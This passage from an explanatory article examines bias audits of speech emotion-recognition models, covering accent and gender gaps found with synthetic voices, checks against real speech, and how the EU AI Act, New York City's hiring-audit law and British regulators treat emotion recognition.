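| Questions answered, General American accent | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Questions answered, Indian accent | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Questions answered, Spanish accent | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Questions answered, Mandarin accent | 88.1% | 89.8% |

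Both models recognized style better in female voices, by 6.2 and 5.1 points. To check whether this could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled whole voices between the groups 10,000 times. Gaps that large appeared in fewer than one shuffle in 1,000. The result fits the small advantage for women that *Emo-bias* found in most of its models.

The accent gaps come from question-answering tests, which measure how well the models understood the sentences, not how well they recognized emotion. The published results don't break down style recognition by accent, so it is still unknown whether these models misread emotion more often in some accents.

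### What one speech generator leaves uncertain

A single program produced every voice, and it may not express style equally well in all of them. If its female voices sound more clearly cheerful or angry than its male ones, any listener would recognize their style more easily, and the gap would reflect how the program generated the voices. People checked the recordings, but the paper reports their agreement on style as one figure for all voices. Separate figures for female and male voices would be the simplest way to test for this difference.

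Shamsaie and Modarressi point out that OpenAI's model had an accent gap too, so the cause can't just be a Google model processing speech from a Google generator. But if the generator's Mandarin-accented speech is less clear than that of real speakers, both companies' models would do worse on it.

They also made three checks against real speech. In the first, a classifier trained on the synthetic voices was tested on people in recorded video calls. It matched their self-reported gender in 96.2% of cases and came within one age band of the right answer in 83%. If there were three bands, as in TRIAD, the age result is weak evidence, because always answering "middle-aged" would score 100%.

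In the second, stronger check, the researchers ranked ten speech encoders on TRIAD and again on 60 hours of real conversation, and the rankings nearly matched (a correlation of 0.93). Gaps for particular groups that were larger in TRIAD also tended to be larger in real speech (a correlation of 0.86). In the third check, transcription of real accented English had 1.78 times as many errors for the worst-served accent as for the best-served, close to the ratio of 1.84 that Koenecke and colleagues found between Black and White speakers.

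These checks make it more likely that TRIAD detects real differences between voices, but none of them tested whether the two closed models recognize emotion better in real women than in real men. Shamsaie and Modarressi recommend using several speech generators next time, along with recordings of people who have agreed to take part.

*Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026), which audits models that judge spoken replies, also relies mainly on synthetic speech and acknowledges the same limit. It found that the models could tell two contrasting cases apart when given both, but failed when they had to judge one at a time. A product normally gets one recording at a time, so an audit should test it that way.

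### What the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines an emotion recognition system as AI whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data includes physical and behavioural characteristics, so the definition covers software that works from pitch and rhythm but not software that reads only a transcript. Software that detects a raised voice or a whisper is covered only if it is used to infer an emotion. The definition excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness.

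Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The ban is somewhat narrower than the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system because it mentions emotions but not intentions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out.

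The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines also apply the ban to job applicants, which matters because Agnew and colleagues report that companies have used emotion analysis in automated hiring decisions. The guidelines do not apply the ban to a call centre that analyses its customers' voices. The queueing software in the example above would therefore be legal in the EU, but the call centre could not legally use the same model to score the staff who answer the calls.

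Where emotion recognition is legal, the Act generally classes it as high-risk. A provider can argue that its system poses no significant risk, but must document that assessment before selling the system.

### The duty to use representative data

Article 10 requires the data for training and testing a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must suit the people the system will be used on and the place and setting where it will be used. Providers must also look for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them.

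The Act sets no numbers, so "sufficiently representative" is open to interpretation. Some common practices would still be hard to defend, such as relying only on American podcasts for a product sold to German pension helplines, or using a corpus without age records, from which the company cannot show that older people are represented.

Testing by race or health needs sensitive personal data, which European privacy law normally restricts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment, lets more companies use such data to find and correct bias, including those that deploy high-risk systems they didn't build. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic data, wouldn't work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards and keep it from other parties. That last condition could make it hard to give labelled recordings to an outside auditor, who might have to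 send the test software to the company instead.

The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules, partly because technical standards weren't ready. The main dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban in workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that a system is analysing their emotions | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for emotion recognition, including representative data | 2 December 2027 |

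The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Systems already on sale when the rules take effect can generally stay on the market without meeting them, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type went on sale. A company could therefore launch a system trained on a narrow corpus in November 2027 and keep selling it.

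### New York City and Britain

New York City takes almost the opposite approach for hiring. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law that requires an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, before an employer uses software that substantially helps decide whom to hire or promote. A score for enthusiasm based on an applicant's voice could fall under it. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination:

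impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If the software selects 30% of one group and 21% of another, the second group's ratio is 0.70. The employer must publish the results, but New York's law sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't require the auditor to check whether the software judged anyone's emotion correctly, or to compare applicants by age, accent or disability. The law has no standard for the training data. The EU sets one but doesn't make companies publish their error rates for each group.

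Britain has relied on existing regulators and general principles such as fairness and transparency, which Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator* lists alongside the European law. In 2022 Britain's data protection regulator warned organizations about emotion analysis, without banning it, and said it had yet to see a system that satisfied data protection requirements.

### Audit it or ban it?

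Some critics think no audit can make emotion recognition acceptable, because a voice isn't a dependable guide to what someone feels. The official reasoning behind the European ban partly supports this view. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) quotes the stated concern about "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability". In other words, the same emotion can sound different on different occasions, different emotions can sound alike, and a pattern found in one group may not hold in another.

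Auditing for gaps between groups addresses only the last of these problems. Software that misreads everyone's feelings equally often would pass. Most audits also compare the software's output with listeners' labels, so a perfect score would mean only that the two match. A fairness certificate could then make a company more confident in a tool that should never have influenced its decisions.

Whether the objection holds depends on what the software is supposed to measure. Listeners' labels are a fair standard for how a recorded announcement comes across, but not for whether an employee is secretly unhappy. An audit that begins with the intended use and sets a minimum accuracy can reject a product sold to detect hidden unhappiness without first comparing groups. Testing is also the only way to find out which of the critics' claims hold for a given system.

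Recital 44 of the Act, which explains the ban, cites the imbalance of power at work and in education as well as concerns about accuracy. Employees can't easily refuse to let an employer analyse their voices, and better software would make that surveillance more intrusive. No audit result can remove this objection, so the case for a ban is strongest where people have little choice.

The exception for medical uses is harder to justify on scientific grounds, because clinicians need to know what patients feel, not just how they sound. Patients may be able to refuse, and a doctor can ask them how they feel, but software that screens callers before they reach a doctor lacks both safeguards unless someone builds them in. Such a system needs the strictest audit, one that checks its output against patients' own reports as well as listeners' labels.
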